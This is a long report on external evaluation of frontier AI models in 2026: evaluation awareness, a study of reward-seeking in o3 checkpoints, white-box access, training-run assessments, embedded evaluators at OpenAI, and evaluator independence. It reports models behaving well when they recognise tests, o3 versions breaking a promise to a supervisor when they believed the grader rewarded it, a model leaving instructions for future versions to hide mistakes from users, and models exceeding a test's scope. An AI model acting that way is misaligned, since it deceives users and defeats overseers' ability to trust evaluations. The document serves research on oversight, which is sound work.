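All this assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose instead that the model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves badly at rate *p* in the other tests and in real use. The evaluator then measures (1 − *a*)*p* instead of *p*, and has to divide the 1% limit from the 300 clean runs by (1 − *a*) to get the limit for real use.

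| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on the rate in real use | Bad outcomes allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,000 |
| 52% | 2.1% | About 21,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 100,000 |
| All | No limit | Up to a million |

As an illustration, the second row uses the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspicion. The evaluator does not know the actual value of *a*, because the model can recognise a test without showing it in its answers. More runs do not help, because if the model recognises every test, a million clean runs provide no more evidence about real use than 300.

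Evaluators can still learn some things about how models behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Tests that catch bad behaviour also remain informative, because if a model misbehaves even when it identifies a situation as a possible test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better when it doesn't. The doubt is mainly about good results, which are the ones a company most wants to cite when it releases a model.

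### Models that aim to please the grader

In its largest study of 2026, Apollo Research tries to get around this problem. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the developer wants, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint paper with OpenAI, calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what the model believes about the grader.

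The researchers trained the false belief into the model because models tended to recognise the deception when the belief was only stated in the instructions. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and trained the model on them. The documents described what the grader and another party wanted, but never how an AI model had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

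Take the choice between single and double quotation marks in a computer program, where neither is better. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single marks and users prefer double ones. A second copy learns the opposite. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single marks:

gap = *R*(grader wants single, users want double) − *R*(grader wants double, users want single)

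Here *R* is the share of programs with mostly single marks. A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the users. The researchers made the grader's and users' preferences conflict because an earlier version of the method had given misleading results. In that version, a model that learned only the grader's preferences often treated them as the users' preferences too. For most of the analysis, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, which makes changes easier to see when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%.

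The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it passed only in part. It correctly identified the models that served the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It did worse on the model trained to serve users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than the method, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

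Then they applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did. Their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions followed the grader more only because they were better at absorbing the documents.

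The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. Each figure below is based on about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
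| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore looked very honest when it believed honesty earned a high score, but mostly broke its word when it believed otherwise. The results were similar in a second scenario, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. An evaluator who saw only the 9% result could not have known that honesty had little to do with it.

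The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product that people used. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not look for. Højmark and colleagues add that future models might detect a planted belief, and evaluation awareness would then return in another form. Still, flaws in the documents cannot easily explain the change between early and late versions, because both were trained on the same ones.

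The study needed partly trained versions of o3 and the means to retrain them, which only OpenAI could provide. Apollo Research has also argued that outside evaluators should assess whole training runs, which would require much deeper access than they usually get.

### Ratings that need no access

SaferAI works from published documents, so it needs no company's permission. It first rated companies on a five-point scale, where a grade above four meant strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the post that introduced the scale, reported that every company fell far short of that grade. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then developed a more detailed method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, comparing the safety frameworks of 12 companies with 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria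 cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the study gives a score, the supporting passages, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

Each criterion has a weight, and the weighted scores add up to the total. In a closely related scheme, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks known from research and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. The two counted equally, so it received 30% for its treatment of known risks. That result had a 40% weight in its score for identifying risks.

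In SaferAI's study, total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 51%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and only Anthropic described a post similar to a chief risk officer. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

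The percentages look more exact than they are, because a different choice of criteria and weights could change the totals. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they check whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also compare a young industry with others that have had decades to develop their rules, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company manages a third of its risks.

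The study is more convincing about the wording of the frameworks. Many companies only promise that they "may consider" an important step, such as a pause in development, or leave open who would decide on it. An auditor cannot check a promise like that, because almost any conduct would be consistent with it. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to a million dollars when a company breaks its own framework, but a breach will be harder to prove if the framework is vague.

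None of the companies appears to have replied publicly to these scores. SaferAI hopes that comparison with competitors will shame low-scoring companies into improving, but the weakened commitments show that publicity has not always been enough. When a company tightens its framework, it may be responding to new laws or the EU's Code of Practice rather than to its score.

The nearest American counterpart, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral AI, which came last. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a range of external testers, whose findings a rating cannot replace.

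## What an evaluator is allowed to see

An external evaluator's access level is what it may see and use, from public queries to model internals, training records and staff. The company being evaluated normally sets this level, which limits the questions the evaluator can answer. SaferAI can rate a company from its published documents, but Apollo Research needed partly trained copies of o3 to find out what explained the model's honesty.

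### From public queries to staff

With no special access, an evaluator can only test the product that any customer can buy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that any filters that block dangerous requests can hide what the model is able to do, and that any limit on how many questions a user can ask may leave the evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics. The results also come too late to influence the release.

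Companies give some evaluators private access to a model before its release. With this "black-box" access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. If the model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator has proved that it can, but a failure does not prove that it can't, because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong instructions or the model may have refused because of its safety training.

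Testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, removes most of the doubt about whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. If this version cannot plan a cyberattack, the released version probably cannot either. If it can, the evaluator can measure how much protection the safeguards add. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 models with fewer safeguards, early versions and some of its own test results, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

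Access to a model's written reasoning helps an evaluator tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability. It also lets the evaluator see when the model writes that it suspects it is being tested.

Access to a model's internals can reveal a suspicion that it is being tested, even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations and gives every possible next word a probability. Grey-box access covers some of this information, while white-box access covers all of it and lets the evaluator train the model further. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test at a rate of 0.8%, while Anthropic's analysis of the activations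 found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An evaluator who could only read the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

With white-box access, an evaluator can also run experiments. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research needed permission to edit o3's reasoning in its earlier study. Removing remarks about tests from that reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%.

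Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, show when a behaviour appeared, and training records can show why, for example because a faulty grader rewarded it. The finished model contains no record of when or why the behaviour appeared.

Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as why the company dropped a test, and they can tell outsiders which records to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

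This access is of little use without enough time. Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they acknowledged these agents had far worse judgement than human researchers.

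### Three access levels and the Code of Practice

Companies and evaluators have had no common way to describe an evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues, who include researchers at GovAI and at Pour Demain in Brussels, proposed one in January 2026. They separate what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluation lasts, which can range from no time before release to more than 20 business days. They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

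| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

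The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it promise to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code does not define this for a particular model, beyond stating that an appropriate measure may follow best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues believe each phrase corresponds to one of their levels and expect the match to change as practice improves.

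Charnock and colleagues read the three phrases as alternatives, which gives companies a good deal of room. A company could offer only black-box access to a powerful new model and still call it appropriate. The suggestions about when each level might be enough come from Charnock and colleagues, not from the Code.

Other parts of the Code are stricter. They require state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, including loss of control. If black-box tests can no longer detect a deceptive model, a company that allows only black-box access may fall short of this requirement. Apollo Research also points out that, under the Code, a company's own evaluators should have access to the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations and other internals. Apollo Research wants external evaluators to get equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it or that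 an alternative works as well. It suggests that guidelines under the AI Act could define state-of-the-art access.

The Code does not require external evaluation in every case. A company may skip it if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. A company may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter in practice, because few organisations can test for something like scheming.

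### The case for examining whole training runs

Apollo Research argues for white-box access because models may recognise that they are being tested, especially without revealing it in their written reasoning. Training can teach a model to produce harmless-looking text, but Apollo Research thinks it is harder to train the signs of deception out of the activations. Evaluators should therefore examine the activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect that a model knows it is being tested or is underperforming on purpose.

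The figures from Mythos Preview support the claim that a model can be aware of a test without saying so. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the result depends on the method. In another analysis, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. An evaluator with white-box access would have better evidence than the text alone, but would still have to interpret it.

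In July 2026 the organisation went further, in Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). A training-run assessment examines the later stages of a model's training, including its checkpoints, its data, the rewards it received and the way the developer responded to warning signs. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A model might begin to scheme during training and still do so when it is finished.
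2. Tests of the finished model would miss this if the model chose its moments well and nobody could understand its reasoning.
3. Earlier versions of the model, or the records of its training, are more likely to reveal it.
4. The developer has too little reason to look for it, and outsiders have too little reason to trust what the developer reports.

Apollo Research accepts that a finished model would escape detection only if it were both careful and hard to understand. A careless schemer would give itself away, as the early version of Claude Opus 4 did. If people could follow a careful schemer's reasoning, they could work out how it would act given a better opportunity. Ordinary tests of finished models are therefore still useful in these easier cases.

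Most of the argument depends on the claim that training reveals more than the finished model does. A tendency might appear while the model is still bad at hiding it, and later training might teach the model to conceal the tendency instead of removing it. There is some evidence that warning signs appear during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began to leave instructions for its future versions to hide mistakes from users. This does not prove that tests of the finished model would have missed the behaviour. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain on the point but thinks it likely, and argues that the assessments would be worth introducing even if it were only plausible. It also admits that scheming could arise without a detectable trace in training, in which case the assessments would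 fail too.

The premise about incentives is easier to accept. Developers study their training runs mainly to find faults that make a product worse. Well-hidden scheming would not do that, so a hurried team has little commercial reason to search for it. Even a developer that searched thoroughly could not publish its evidence without giving away secrets. An outsider could inspect the evidence and publish only the conclusion, as financial auditors do. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

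It suggests that companies give evaluators access in stages. They could begin with checkpoint evaluations, either running the evaluator's tests themselves and returning the results or letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. The second option is more useful because the evaluator can follow up on a surprising answer.

A data inspection would cover the material the model learned from and what it did during training. It could show whether training had repeatedly rewarded scheming, which would be much more worrying than finding scheming in an artificial test. To limit the risk to its secrets, a company could begin with an old training run, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

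A process review would examine the developer's decisions. Suppose the developer notices alarming reasoning in a model, trains it on more reassuring examples, and repeats this whenever the problem returns. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the developer may have selected a model whose reasoning looks harmless without changing what it tends to do. Nobody yet knows how many repairs are too many, so the first reviewers could be better at describing the problem than judging it.

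Unlike tests of finished models, much of this work could happen while training continues, so the company would not have to delay its release. But the methods hardly exist. Researchers have not yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, and Apollo Research concedes that it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Evaluators cannot learn how without access, which companies hesitate to grant to people who lack that expertise.

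In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added two reasons that do not depend on hidden scheming. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Second, the danger also depends on the company's monitors and on how staff respond to an alarm, which no test of the model alone can measure. The first reason is the strongest part of the case because it rests on a real event. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an evaluator who waited for the finished model could not have caught it.

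### What companies risk by opening up

An evaluator with deep access could leak secrets, carelessly or on purpose. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from employees who may have no experience of it.

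The most systematic European treatment of these worries comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
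- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromise of login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

Any of these might end with somebody using the model as a weapon.

The paper's access–risk matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each of these risks under six kinds of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. A company can look up the kind of access a test requires, see which risks are serious, and choose its precautions. These may be technical, procedural or contractual, and the paper assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind them include giving people only the access they need and ending it at a fixed time.

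The matrix makes it harder for a company to refuse access on general security grounds. The company has to say which risk it fears, and an evaluator can then offer a precaution against that risk. A single scale from black-box to white-box doesn't show these differences between risks. For example, a stolen password can cause trouble even if its owner could only send queries.

The severity ratings are expert judgements and do not measure how often anything has gone wrong. They come from three online workshops held between October and December 2025, and the paper as a whole drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies. Google, which supported the project, is a developer with an interest in how much access outsiders get. Hurel and colleagues nonetheless argue that external evaluation matters and that poorly understood security risks are holding it back. They left out models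 that anyone can download, as well as access by regulators, so the matrix is little help in deciding what the AI Office should be able to see.

Apollo Research draws a different distinction, between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets that fit into a few sentences. Training data is mostly the first kind, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much can leave them. A clever training method is the second kind. No technical control can make an evaluator forget it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators often need to know such methods to make sense of the training data, so the access that could tell them most about a model's training is also the hardest to secure.

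Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries could probably deal with these problems. Auditors elsewhere work in supervised document rooms and use accounts that expire. Technical methods can also let someone analyse a model without seeing its secrets, but they need to become more efficient for very large computations.

A test can itself cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the British government's institute had told it about problems in a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Companies can reasonably ask how an evaluator will contain a capable model before they hand over a version with fewer safeguards. The same question applies to the companies, given what happened in July.

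### The promises of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside an AI company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators as the first step in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and his company pledged to admit them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

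The companies promised evaluators "employee-like" access before anyone had agreed on what that means. Employees have different levels of access, and a salesperson may know less about a model's training than an outside researcher. METR offered a more useful standard in October. According to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions typically has.

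On 29 September, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US president. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could arrange an independent assessment without giving anyone the access an employee has.

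OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting the models' internal workings. Apollo Research is the only one of the four based in Europe.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
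| Apollo Research | Whether models might work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | OpenAI decides which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | – | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
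| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | – | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR may also carry out a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations had not agreed on its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### What Apollo Research agreed to

A team of six from Apollo Research is to work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its subject is narrower than scheming in general. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. It will examine four claims:

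1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims come almost unchanged from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which argued on 1 October that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue safely. The four claims support one another. For instance, if a model's reasoning is not detectable, a lack of recorded attempts at subversion is only weak evidence that none took place.

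For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems. It also promised records of the changes it made during training, the behaviour its monitors had flagged, and computing power for independent tests. These promises include elements of all three kinds of training-run assessment that Apollo Research had proposed in July. UA.News adds that the team will see the relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning, including the reasoning and rewards where available.

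OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, poses a security risk or would expose its intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad. It selects which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo Research can suggest names.

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms for publication. Apollo Research will publish one report on whether training encouraged subversion and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will explain the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any question the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check them.

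Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, the team could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or the system's records showed it. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and how this limited the team's conclusions.

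The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, which is a fair concern in a public report. It also gives the company some control over the most sensitive testimony. The main check on that control is Apollo Research's right to describe the conditions of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers should then at least learn when evidence is missing.

### Is this the access of an employee?

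In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is deeper than outsiders have generally had, but not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had also said the terms of its own pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The restrictions on contact with staff are the clearest departure from Altman's promise. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx asked NPR's readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She also said only two of the four seemed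 to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

Redactions reduce what the public can learn from an evaluator's access, which matters as much as limits on the access itself when an assessment is meant to inform outsiders. They do not break a promise of employee-like access, because employees cannot publish confidential information either. Transluce's agreement restricts publication the most. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish the results. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

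Critics also object to what the assessments cover. thezvi argues that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this would be an audit in the strict sense, and is where access to staff and internal messages would help most. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that external evaluators had been negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, and wondered why they had to after a public promise.

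Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, complains that the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each. Setting different terms is easier to defend than having the final say, because assessing training requires different material from reviewing tests. But it makes it difficult to compare the results or to see which restrictions were necessary.

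OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It says it is giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and has to balance this against security and confidentiality. NPR reports that OpenAI also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These are reasonable grounds for starting with a limited pilot, but they do not explain why the company promised employee-like access in September if it considered such access too risky or too poorly defined.

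Some critics still welcome the programme. Nathan Calvin thought METR's part extremely narrow but called the four agreements reasonable collaborations, provided they lead to broader ones. Before 2026, external evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. The programme now offers access to checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems, which meets several of the requests Apollo Research made in July.

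### The dispute of December 2026

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to EconoTimes, he wrote that the company took the assignment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says that the disputed part is reinforcement learning.

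Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo Research could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

Both accounts could be partly right. A single training run may be very large and still be only part of one model's training. OpenAI had also divided the work into two stages, so Chen may have been describing the start of the pilot while Meinke was describing what he had come to expect of the whole pilot. If the narrow scope applied throughout, the team could still study whether that run had encouraged subversion, but it would have much less basis for judging whether models had attempted subversion during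 internal use, because the records of one training run do not cover what employees' AI agents did afterwards.

Nightingale's researchers had come to a similar view. In a memorandum, they called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo Research would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing after four months, but more useful than a favourable report based on too little evidence.

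Infobae reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit lies. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If Apollo Research published a similar list, outsiders could see how far OpenAI's offer fell short of what the team needed.

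## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent of a company to the extent that the company cannot influence what it examines, concludes and publishes. An evaluator can be free of one kind of influence and still be open to another. Apollo Research normally charges the companies it evaluates, yet it publicly criticised OpenAI in December 2026. METR charges nothing but still needs the companies to give it access.

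### Six parts of independence

Ownership determines who can appoint an evaluator's leaders, sell it or close it, so an evaluator owned by an AI company would not be independent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined. If it had accepted, the same researchers might have done the same work, but OpenAI would have been evaluating itself.

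Payment includes fees, grants, investments, free services and any other business between the evaluator and the company it evaluates. The other business can matter more than the evaluation fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, the firm ignored them rather than upset a valuable client.

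An independent evaluator needs to choose both what it examines and how. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessments. But an evaluator that chooses its methods freely can still miss the main danger if the company decides which model or training run it can examine.

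Freedom to publish means the evaluator can release its findings without the company's consent. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies disputed this, at least in part. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause protects legitimate secrets, but it also gives the company a partial veto over findings that rest on confidential evidence.

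An evaluator's staff may have ties to AI companies through shares, friendships, and past or future jobs. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company often cannot sell their shares for some time, and that an evaluator's staff may later take jobs at companies they once examined. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. An evaluator can reduce and disclose these ties, but it would struggle to find good staff who have none.

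Finally, evaluators depend on companies for future access. A company can punish an unwelcome finding by keeping the evaluator out next time, even if it does not pay the evaluator. According to Reuters, companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would make leaks between competitors less likely, but it would also make an embedded evaluator more dependent on the company it was examining.

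### Four hard cases

The table shows scores for four evaluators as of late 2026. "Strong" means the companies have little or no hold over the evaluator, "partial" means they have some hold but face a real limit, and "weak" means they can largely decide the matter. The scores are judgements about each evaluator's position, not about anyone's honesty. A dash marks a missing score.

| Part | Apollo Research | METR | Faculty (Accenture) | UK AI Security Institute |
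|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Partial: private investors | Strong: non-profit | Partial: parent has a joint business group with Anthropic | Strong: part of the state |
| Payment | Partial: market-rate fees, never tied to results | Strong: no pay, but free use of models | Weak: Anthropic pays it and does other business with its parent | Strong: public money |
| Choice of questions | Partial: agrees the scope with the company | Partial: OpenAI accepted only a narrower proposal | – | Partial: could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards |
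| Freedom to publish | Partial: redactions, and limits on staff testimony | Partial: no veto at Anthropic, but redactions | Weak: Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Partial: state and company secrets |
| Staff ties | Partial: recusal over financial interests | Partial: disclosed personal ties | – | – |
| Future access | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

When Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, and the new company bought that property from the non-profit at the firm's valuation. Donors had paid for much of the earlier work, so a cheap sale would have passed the value of their gifts to private investors. Those investors include the venture firms 50Y and Juniper Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. None of the investors Apollo named is a company whose models it tests.

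The greater risk comes from Watcher, the product those investors are funding. Apollo Research said it would offer its tools for monitoring AI agents first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Some of the companies it evaluates could also become Watcher customers, and Apollo might then lose a sale as well as an evaluation contract if it wrote a harsh report.

Apollo Research reserved the third seat on its board for a "mission director" to protect its purpose, and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project. He told NPR that AI companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators, so he is likely to notice when Apollo Research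 accepts bad terms. The reserved seats make objections likely, but the other directors can outvote one mission director out of three, or two out of six, unless mission directors also have a veto. Apollo Research said in January that it was still working on further safeguards.

METR, an American non-profit, says on its website that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models, which it also uses for its research and engineering. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in a report that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. It also disclosed that it worked in a research centre that hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Critics including David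 Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

METR's freedom to publish has varied even at a single company. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over their findings and may require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

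A separate METR project, which began before the embedded work, shows how much redactions can matter. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace, though investors may have liked it shortly before the company's planned stock market flotation. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. He also wrote "We redacted a lot", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions kept METR from presenting its more detailed estimates in full.

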